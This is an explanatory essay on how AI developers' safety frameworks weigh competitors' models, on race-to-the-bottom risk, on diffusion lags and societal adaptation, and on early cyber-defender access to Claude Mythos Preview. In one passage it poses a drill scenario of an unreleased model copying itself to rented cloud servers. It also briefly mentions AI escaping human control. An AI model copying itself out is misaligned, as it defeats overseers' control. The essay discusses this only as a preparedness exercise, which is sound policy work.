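Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Each report must give the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic has promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where it thinks its own contribution is small. Readers should therefore be able to see the absolute risk (the 9.6%) as well as the developer's contribution to it (the 1.8 points).

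If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must also compare Anthropic's current and future models and safeguards with those of competitors, and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must set out the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

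Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. The extra approvals make it harder to invoke marginal risk casually, but the company itself judges whether the role is "major", and executives who want to go ahead have an incentive to decide that it isn't.

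### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour would change what the company does. In two of them, "highly capable" describes a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or loses its lead.

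If competitors have highly capable models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any single safeguard that works much better than its own and that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. This applies to models of any ability but does not require a delay.

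The first two promises leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, three careful and one careless. It has no clear lead, and because of the careless one it can't say that all its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither promise to delay applies. The rewrite was meant to deal with this situation, and it is also where outsiders might most want a promise. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

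The appendix was nearly tested in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic had not seen the necessary acceleration in current models but expected it from future ones. The policy allows this because a company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

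A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, though without certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one is about a particular model and the other is about the company's overall pace. But the promises about competitors depend on a highly capable *model*, and it is unclear whether an expected trend counts as one. The promise for a company in the lead does, however, cover models it will "imminently develop". According to Zinner, Anthropic was still evaluating the implications.

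The episode gives some support to the argument about incentives, because Anthropic declared a threshold that it had previously found burdensome to declare. The declaration may also have been easier to make because it now has fewer consequences.

### OpenAI's clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability in the same category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

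The threshold stays fixed, so a later model that reaches it is still rated High, but OpenAI could apply weaker safeguards to it than it would have applied to the first such model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune's warning about the clause's reach is fair, though the clause would still require some safeguards on the model.

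Under Section 4.2, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in every decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, using public evidence about those companies' safeguards. Section 4.2 does not include the conditions in Section 4.3. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarise or redact it, so outsiders might not learn how much a rival's model affected a decision.

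OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is most useful when the rival is a company with moderately good safeguards. If the rival is a downloaded model that refuses nothing, almost any safeguard would meet the requirement. OpenAI would then have to rely on the condition about overall risk, which depends on how many attackers would switch to that model.

Safeguards can use enough computing to make such a clause tempting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use that capacity for research or to lower prices. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its legal duties, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The rewrite that began in August could change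 or remove Section 4.3.

### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025, the company added a sentence saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, in the version that Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced as its most comprehensive so far. The company marked the announcement as updated in April 2026, so the September wording may not be the latest.

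The September text keeps a narrower form of the idea, mainly for the security of weights. Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is a plausible use of marginal risk, because a thief gains little from stealing weights if equally good ones are free to download. But the argument holds only if the models are equivalent, including in what they can do after an attacker retrains them.

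Google DeepMind also writes that its security recommendations would be of "limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. This argument belongs in the right-hand column of the table, where the benefit of each lab's effort depends on the last lab to join. The argument is less convincing for a lab that is ahead, because its weights may be the only ones worth stealing for some months.

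In the frameworks they published in February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider other models earlier, using the comparison partly to decide whether a model counts as dangerous at all. Meta's critical threshold applies only if the feared scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon asks whether it adds materially to public research and existing tools, which may include other models. The second company to develop a capability might therefore never reach its own threshold. At OpenAI, by contrast, the second model would at least be rated High, and the company would have to explain any weaker safeguards.

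### Can a lab know what its rivals are doing?

To use a competitor clause properly, a lab has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the lab's own safeguards would not add much risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of these.

Labs struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model needed them. A rival's model is harder to assess because the published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. The rival's safeguards are also hard to compare, since some may be secret and different techniques can work equally well. If a lab overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it may relax its own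 safeguards without good reason, and commercial pressure makes both mistakes more likely.

A recent outside review suggests that it is hard to confirm whether a developer has crossed a capability threshold, even with unusual access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that serves as an early warning. Anthropic publicly estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. If METR could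 not settle the matter with Anthropic's help, OpenAI would find it hard to "rigorously confirm" anything similar about an uncooperative competitor.

Companies can reduce the problem by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The problem is much smaller for open-weight models, because anyone can download one, run the same tests and remove its refusals. In the opening case, A could check B's model in June far more thoroughly than a closed competitor's. The clauses are therefore easiest to apply to a model that is already widely available.

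Companies would still have to estimate the effect on total risk, and their frameworks do not explain how they would do this or how large an increase would count as meaningful. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as biology and cybersecurity, even though loss of control is more like the independent accidents in the middle column, where a rival's carelessness does little to justify a company's own. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from using the clause for self-improvement, provided that it makes the estimate honestly.

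### Many small steps down

Even accurate assessments could leave everyone worse off. Suppose the five labs each start with a 0.2% risk, for a total of 1%. One relaxes its safeguards and its risk rises to 2%, which brings the total to 2.8%. As the others follow one at a time, the total rises to 4.5%, 6.3%, 7.9% and 9.6%. No lab has added more than 1.8 points, and each after the first can point to another that relaxed before it. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because the increases are so small that nobody notices the total. They also describe a faster version, a race to the bottom, in which one company drops its safeguards and the rest follow at once to avoid losing business.

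OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to weaken safeguards, and it would help if every company had it. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI's safeguards scored ten out of ten and a rival's scored five, OpenAI could drop to six. A rival with the same rule could not then use OpenAI to justify going lower, since OpenAI would still be better protected. But a rival without the rule could drop to three, which would let OpenAI drop to four. The least careful company would still determine where the others end up, though they would stay slightly above it.

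A lab may be legally liable for a harm even if other developers' models would have caused it anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. A lab that had recognised a risk, guarded against it and then dropped its safeguards because a competitor did would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

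Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also spread good practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and customers, and other companies copy them. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards fits this idea, and GovAI would like other companies to make the same promise.

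Amodei describes his own company's strategy and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence for the size of the effect. He also admits that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Practices that help with recruitment may spread well, while those that need a lot of resources, such as monitoring that uses a fifth of a company's computing, may not.

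### How much the promises are worth

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite, mainly because it dropped the implied promise to pause. A company that deploys a dangerous model after promising not to will attract far more criticism than one that publishes a report admitting the risk. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken their own promises without adding the new reports.

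Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the exception in the footnote, but that would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. The third option was to drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund preferred this option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

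This defence is better at explaining why Anthropic had to drop the old promise than why its new ones are so modest. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before deploying models above a certain level of ability. These promises would take few resources to keep and would not depend on what competitors do.

The new arrangements have produced some results, though Anthropic still chooses its own goals and grades most of its own work. It sets public, non-binding safety goals and reports its progress on them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, Anthropic finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, which it compared with the results of its public bug bounties. METR's review of the August Risk Report is stronger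 evidence of results, because the policy's minimum rule requires an outside review only for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, and Anthropic did not think it had such a model at the time.

Anthropic's own logic implies that only rules covering all frontier developers would solve the problem. Williams and Freund thought the company had done less to obtain such rules than that logic required. Mowshowitz (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in October. He argued that a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's November essay proposed legislation with outside testing and limits on the pace of development. That is closer to what the rewrite called for, though the company's influence on the final law will matter more than the essay.

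### Relaxing a model's safeguards or protecting everyone else

Nearly all these clauses use what competitors can do to decide how strictly the company should guard its own model. Diffusion planning uses the same information to decide what else now needs protection. In the opening case, B's release in June could allow A to loosen its filters, which would save A money and lead to fewer refusals for legitimate security teams. But a hospital with unpatched software would be in as much danger as before, or slightly more if some attackers preferred A's model. Under a diffusion plan, the expected release date would be the deadline for patching the hospital's software.

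The clauses also take effect too late for that purpose. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival's model exists and lacks comparable safeguards before it adjusts its own safeguards. If it then announces the change, as Section 4.3 requires, defenders will learn that an equally dangerous and less guarded model is in circulation, but they would have benefited more from knowing this five months earlier.

Anthropic's policy comes closer to providing such a warning. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead in a dangerous industry, it must analyse how competitors' future models and safeguards compare with its own. That analysis could also help software makers and health agencies estimate how long they have to prepare. But Anthropic doesn't have to produce it otherwise, and may redact parts of the published version. A company that is well ahead of its rivals and keeps its safeguards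 strict would have no duty under this clause to estimate when those rivals will catch up, even though defenders would then have the most time to use the estimate.

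## What would a safety framework built around diffusion contain?

If company A estimated in January when its rivals would catch up, and told the people who run hospital software, those people would have until June to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer, which is the diffusion lag treated as time for society to prepare. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wants governments to rely mainly on such buffers instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

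### Why a fixed ability gets harder to contain

Toner accepts most of the argument made by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that nobody can reliably stop them all. They conclude that governments must deny malicious actors access to models with these capabilities by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner thinks this is the wrong goal, especially over more than a couple of years.

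Her reason is that matching any given older model keeps getting cheaper, as Pilz and colleagues also found. A government can find out who is closest to human-level AI by watching the few largest computing clusters. Guarding against a model that could help a novice to engineer smallpox is harder, because that ability stays just as dangerous after better models appear, and more people can afford it each year.

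Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

This argument shows that permanent control is a bad bet, but a delay of a few months may still be worthwhile. Toner wants frontier developers to continue keeping their newest models private for a while, because that creates the buffer. Her suggestions for using the time include teaching power and water system operators about the attacks they will soon face, building the best models' cyber abilities into ordinary defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She adds that these are probably not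 the right recommendations, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

To help identify suitable safety measures, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Frontier AI safety frameworks mostly act on the first two steps. Adaptation means reducing the damage from the last three, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

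Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to one person) to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Society can *avoid* the harmful use by making it harder or less attractive. The company might hide its employees' names and contact details, and the police might make punishment more likely. If the emails go out anyway, the company can *defend* itself with staff training, tools that flag suspicious messages, and a rule that opening the most sensitive files requires a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets in and sells the files to a foreign government, the company can *remedy* some of the damage if it has already planted false documents among the real ones.

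An attack on a hospital's power supply would call for different measures of the same three kinds. Governments can agree to pursue cyberterrorists across borders, engineers can use AI to find and patch flaws, and the hospital can keep backup generators. The generators work however the attacker cut the power, and they also work when a storm causes the outage.

The borders between the categories are blurry, and a planner doesn't need to settle them. The scheme is most useful for spotting a plan that spends its whole budget on one category. A health ministry that has paid only for software repairs has no other protection in place if an attacker finds a flaw the repairers missed.

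Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to building flood defences, and controls on models to cutting carbon emissions. They cite an estimate that adaptation gets 27% of climate finance. They give no equivalent figure for AI, but observe that most work on the risks of advanced systems focuses on controlling the systems.

### Will the defence be ready?

Any of these measures can be a good idea and still come too late. Defences arrive in time if

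*A* ≤ *D* + *W*

where *A* is the time the defence takes, *D* is the diffusion lag and *W* is the advance warning from forecasts. *A* runs from the warning until the defence works, so it includes the months a ministry spends finding the money. *W* is the time between the warning and the first model with the ability. If nobody outside the company hears about the ability until after that model exists, *W* is negative.

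The table applies the condition to two invented defences and a lag of five months.

| Defence | *A* (months) | *D* | *W* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, begun the day the first model passes its test | 3 | 5 | 0 | Ready 2 months early |
| The same repair, after the developer keeps quiet for 3 months | 3 | 5 | −3 | 1 month late |
| Two-year public-health programme, no forecast | 24 | 5 | 0 | 19 months late |
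| The same programme, with a year's warning | 24 | 5 | 12 | 7 months late |
| The same programme, with 19 months' warning | 24 | 5 | 19 | Just in time |

A prompt warning is enough for the software repair, but the public-health programme, like the vaccine stockpile in the opening example, has to start before there is a finished model to test.

Toner's two ways to enlarge the buffer are to delay the spread (a larger *D*) and to forecast specific abilities earlier (a larger *W*). If the health programme relied on delay alone, the lag would have to grow from five months to twenty-four. Planners can also shorten *A* by building general equipment in advance. A country with vaccine factories that can switch to a new product might need only months after the warning. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that somebody has to build and fund this infrastructure before resilience efforts can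 grow. It also warns that designing and releasing a bioweapon with AI may be much easier than making a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population.

*A* can also grow just when it matters. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), new cyber abilities abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If every flaw needed fixing and repairs continued at the old pace, work that once took three months would take almost three years. AI can also help write the repairs, but hospitals still have to test and install them.

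### A different lag for each attacker

So far *D* has been a single number, but some attackers won't wait for an open-weight release. A spy agency might steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or train an imitation. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyzes this difference in access mathematically. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the ability. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain a piece of software, keeping the model private may delay the defenders more than the attackers.

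One of the policies Commey studies is a defender-first window. Selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets it at a fixed later time, τ. The window gives a real head start only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before an attacker finds a substitute:

*T<sub>P</sub>* < min(*T<sub>S</sub>*, τ)

Here *T<sub>P</sub>* is when the protection is in place and *T<sub>S</sub>* is when a sophisticated attacker gets a substitute. This resembles the condition *A* ≤ *D* with no forecast, except that both times are random. Commey assumes that each event has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, μ for the defenders and λ for the attackers. The probability of a head start is then

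μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

Suppose repairs take three months on average (μ = 4 a year) and the window lasts five months. Commey's baseline rate for attackers is λ = 0.95 a year, or about 13 months on average. The formula then gives a 71% chance that the repair finishes in time. The table above showed the same repair finishing with two months to spare because it treated the averages as certain.

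Doubling the window to ten months raises the probability to 80%. Halving the average repair time raises it to 87%, because a longer window doesn't stop attackers who find a way in on their own. The attackers' rate is an assumption, and the constant-chance assumption fits break-ins better than long projects, since it gives even a two-year vaccine programme some chance of finishing in a week. With different numbers, doubling the window could help more than halving the repair time. But the calculation is a good reason to spend on faster repairs as well as longer secrecy.

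Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish their model weights. Opportunistic criminals, who have few other ways to get the capability, gain the most from an open release, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Each of the four policies Commey models, from tight control to almost unrestricted release, comes out best under some assumptions.

### What the plan has to specify

The timing condition determines most of what a diffusion-based framework needs. Estimating *D* requires a forecast of when the ability will be widely available, with its uncertainty included. For the hospital software, the forecast might give a 10% chance of an open-weight equivalent within three months, 50% within five and 90% within nine. It has to be specific to the ability, because measured lags differ between abilities. The Singapore Consensus gives a range of three to twelve months. It also has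 to be specific to the attacker, since a ransomware gang and a spy agency will acquire the ability at different times.

The plan then needs a trigger that leaves enough time. Planners can find the latest start date by subtracting *A* from the early date in the forecast. If they plan for the three-month lag, the software repair has to start on the day company A's model passes the test. The two-year health programme has to start 21 months before that day, so its trigger must be something weaker than a passed test, such as a trial in which a current model gives novices some help. OpenAI had written that its Deep Research models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known pathogens, and Toner thought this was enough warning to begin.

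Governments may not be set up to act so early. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. A warning of 21 months fits within that limit, but the 33 months' warning needed for a defence that takes three years does not.

The plan also has to specify each defence precisely enough for planners to estimate *A* realistically, for instance "install these twelve repairs and keep an offline copy of patient records". The categories of Bernardi and colleagues help here, because planners who expect the repairs to be late can at least finish the backups.

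Someone has to be responsible for all this before the trigger is met. Mengesha and colleagues suggest testing a government by imagining that a specific event happened today, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud servers, and asking who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. For diffusion, the event could be the publication of company B's weights. The exercise doesn't require any predictions, and it reveals a gap if officials can't say who would call the hospitals.

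Testing whether the defences are ready is harder. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock and its longer-term adaptation. They suggest indicators such as how quickly organisations install software patches, how large the stockpiles of medical countermeasures are, and whether suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. When they tried this on Australia, they found several things to improve, including its stockpiles, but could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because many of their sources only ranked countries against one another and no one had defined an adequate level.

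A country could come top of such a ranking and still be unready. A better test for a diffusion plan would be a particular task, such as whether a hospital can restore its records from the offline copy within a day. Britain already runs a broader exercise of this kind. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 national response capabilities and, for the first time, included a team that tried to find their weaknesses.

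Finally, the plan needs a rule for what to do when defences are behind schedule. The responsible body can add staff, disconnect the systems it hasn't repaired, or put more effort into recovery. It can also ask developers to hold back releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets its risk threshold by comparing the danger of an open release with what society can absorb at the time, so the same model could be too dangerous to publish in January and acceptable in September.

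This principle is sensible for a developer willing to wait, but the framework leaves the decision to a holistic judgement instead of setting a test for each factor. A company that wants to publish could easily persuade itself that society is ready. The judgement would be more credible if the body responsible for the defences made it.

### A sample clause

The two clauses below respond to the same result. The numbers are only illustrations.

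| Model-based clause | Diffusion-based clause |
|---|---|
| If company A's tests show that one of its models can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software without expert help, company A will not release the model until it has secured the weights and put effective safeguards against misuse in place. | If any developer's model passes the same test, the national cyber agency will publish, within a week, the date by which it sees a 10% chance of an equally able open-weight model. By that date, the agency will see to it that 95% of hospitals have repaired the flaws on its list and restored their records from an offline copy in a drill. Company A will give the agency its results within two days and give the repair teams access to the model. If fewer than half of the hospitals are ready halfway to the date, the agency will send reserve crews and order hospitals to disconnect unrepaired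 systems, and company A will postpone any wider release. |

Suppose the agency sets the date three months after the January test. There are 1,000 hospitals, and its crews can repair 150 a month, as in the earlier example. Halfway through, they have repaired 225, far short of 500, so the last sentence applies. Reaching 950 by the deadline would take about 483 repairs a month, more than three times the normal rate. The agency probably can't hire enough people in six weeks and will have to disconnect a lot of equipment. That is bad for the hospitals, but it is better for the agency to learn it is behind in mid-February than in April.

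The left-hand clause is much easier to write and enforce, because company A controls everything in it. Most of the duties in the right-hand clause belong to an agency that company A can't command, so company A could put only its own duties into its framework, which are sharing results, giving access and postponing release. The agency's duties need a law or at least a formal agreement. Company A would also keep the left-hand clause, because without the safeguards in that clause there would be no lag to use.

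A clause for the health programme would need an earlier trigger, such as an independent panel estimating a 25% chance that some model will reach the threshold within two years.

### When the forecast is wrong

Forecasts of AI have a poor record, and Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude.

This is less of a problem for the software repair than for the health programme. By the time the repair starts, a model with the ability exists, and planners only have to estimate how soon others will copy it. They can base that estimate on several years of measured lags, and if they assume a short lag, most errors will mean the repair is finished earlier than needed. For the health programme, planners also have to predict an ability that no model has yet.

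Governments can still act sensibly on a weak forecast. On a simple comparison of costs, a $100 million programme that would prevent $1 billion of damage if a capability arrives is worth starting once the chance of arrival is above 10%. The spending would pay off on average even if forecasters were wrong almost nine times out of ten. But politicians may lose office after nine false alarms, and a health ministry that has cancelled other work for them will be slower to respond to the next one.

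It helps to choose long programmes that are useful anyway, such as better disease surveillance. Better forecasts would help too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that the field relies on a narrow set of methods and suggests tournaments on intermediate milestones. A good tournament question would be "When will an open-weight model pass this hacking test?", because it has a clear answer, probably within a year, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

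Disagreement can block action even when the evidence is good. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, in which governments argue about where a threshold lies or whether the world has crossed it. The plan could reduce this problem by starting the repairs automatically when the panel's estimate passes the agreed figure and requiring anyone who wants to stop them to publish a reason.

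### Who does the work?

An AI company can't build most of these defences, but it alone can supply early test results and access to the model. It can also control when it releases the model. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually to give society longer to adapt. For company A, this would only postpone the problem if the hospitals did nothing with the extra months.

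A bigger danger is that nobody performs a duty that everybody shares. The software maker can blame hospitals for not installing a patch, the hospitals can blame the ministry for not paying, and the ministry can say that AI companies created the danger. AI developers may give defenders only months to act. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

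The sample clause tries to prevent this by making one agency accountable for the result, with a public deadline and a halfway review. It will fail if the agency lacks money or the authority to issue orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says policymakers still have to decide whether and how to encourage and fund such efforts. One possible source of money is a levy on the developers whose models create the need, though it would miss foreign companies that release their weights for free.

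There is also an economic argument for public funding. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting problem. If they do, a country's gain from AI will depend on what is left after paying for accidents and misuse, so a finance ministry that wants growth from AI has a reason to pay for offline backups.

### The case for putting resilience first

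The strongest supporters of this approach would make it central. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and set out the view behind it. The paper sorts opinions about AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow such changes, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. They argue that many heads of AI companies accept the power and ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. Others defend existing institutions and want AI to fit around them. The missing quadrant is people who take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

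Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If that is right, making each model safe and limiting access to it won't be enough. They favour a broad set of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

Kapoor and Narayanan had argued this at greater length in May, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Restricting access relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it everywhere. Resilience spreads the defences out, so an attacker who gets a capable model still has to get past protections such as DNA suppliers' screening, hospitals' repaired software and banks' fraud checks.

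Another worry is liberty. If governments tried seriously to keep an ability from spreading, they would probably have to license models and restrict open weights, and they might end up controlling what researchers can publish. In the 1990s, the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

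Their main historical evidence comes from cybersecurity. Automated tools that anyone can download have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders adopted these tools and had an advantage over attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. Earlier, when worms began to spread across the internet, the response was better browsers, payments for people who reported flaws, and faster repairs, rather than a ban on computers.

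Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful, and that 15-year-olds could briefly knock major shopping sites offline. Society can recover from that kind of disruption, but a brief period of vulnerability to pathogens could kill a great many people. For some dangers, no plausible warning would satisfy the timing condition.

There is also a tension in Kapoor and Narayanan's position. They think AI will transform the economy slowly because organisations are slow to change, but hospitals and health ministries are organisations too, so the same slowness lengthens *A*. Attackers can move as soon as *D* runs out, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt the technology. They partly concede the problem when they explain why governments have neglected resilience. Building resilience takes many agencies working together,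 and the US federal government has so many veto points that a single order restricting AI companies looks easier. They would rather fix the policymaking process. That may well be right in the long run, but the process is unlikely to be fixed within a five-month lag.

They call existing efforts, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing for cyber defenders, important but insufficient. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. The Centre for Future Generations goes further, saying that social preparation must "reinforce, not replace" governance of the models themselves.

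Others doubt that society will have time to adapt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and will then overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on. For the timing condition, this would mean that new dangers arrive faster than forecasters can name them, and that the same agencies have to build several defences at once. Toner shares some of this worry, and writes that she wouldn't particularly like our chances if several new threats came within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also doesn't extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

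## What happened when labs gave cyber defenders early access?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access so that they could repair their software before other AI developers caught up. OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. The two programmes are the fullest trial so far of Toner's adaptation buffer.

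### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to its strength in programming and reasoning (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, the test of finding known flaws, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*.

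Eleven organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's stated reason for restricting access was capability diffusion. It wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to developers who would not deploy them safely, and the restriction gave defenders a head start. The restriction also served as a safeguard on the model itself. In May, Anthropic admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like this.

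Anthropic did not say in its announcement how long the head start would last. *Everything an AI Knows about another AI*, a blog post from April, reports second-hand that the company expected other labs to have similar models in six to eighteen months. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a security executive at the firm Corridor, said he expected open-weight models to catch up in about six months, which would give defenders until early October.

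### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Some large organisations also fixed the flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in all of April, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release.

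Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of these projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. People checked 1,752 of those and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

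Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by 22 May, and they had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a lower patch rate for all severities combined, with 97 of 1,596 reported flaws patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write the patches fast enough.

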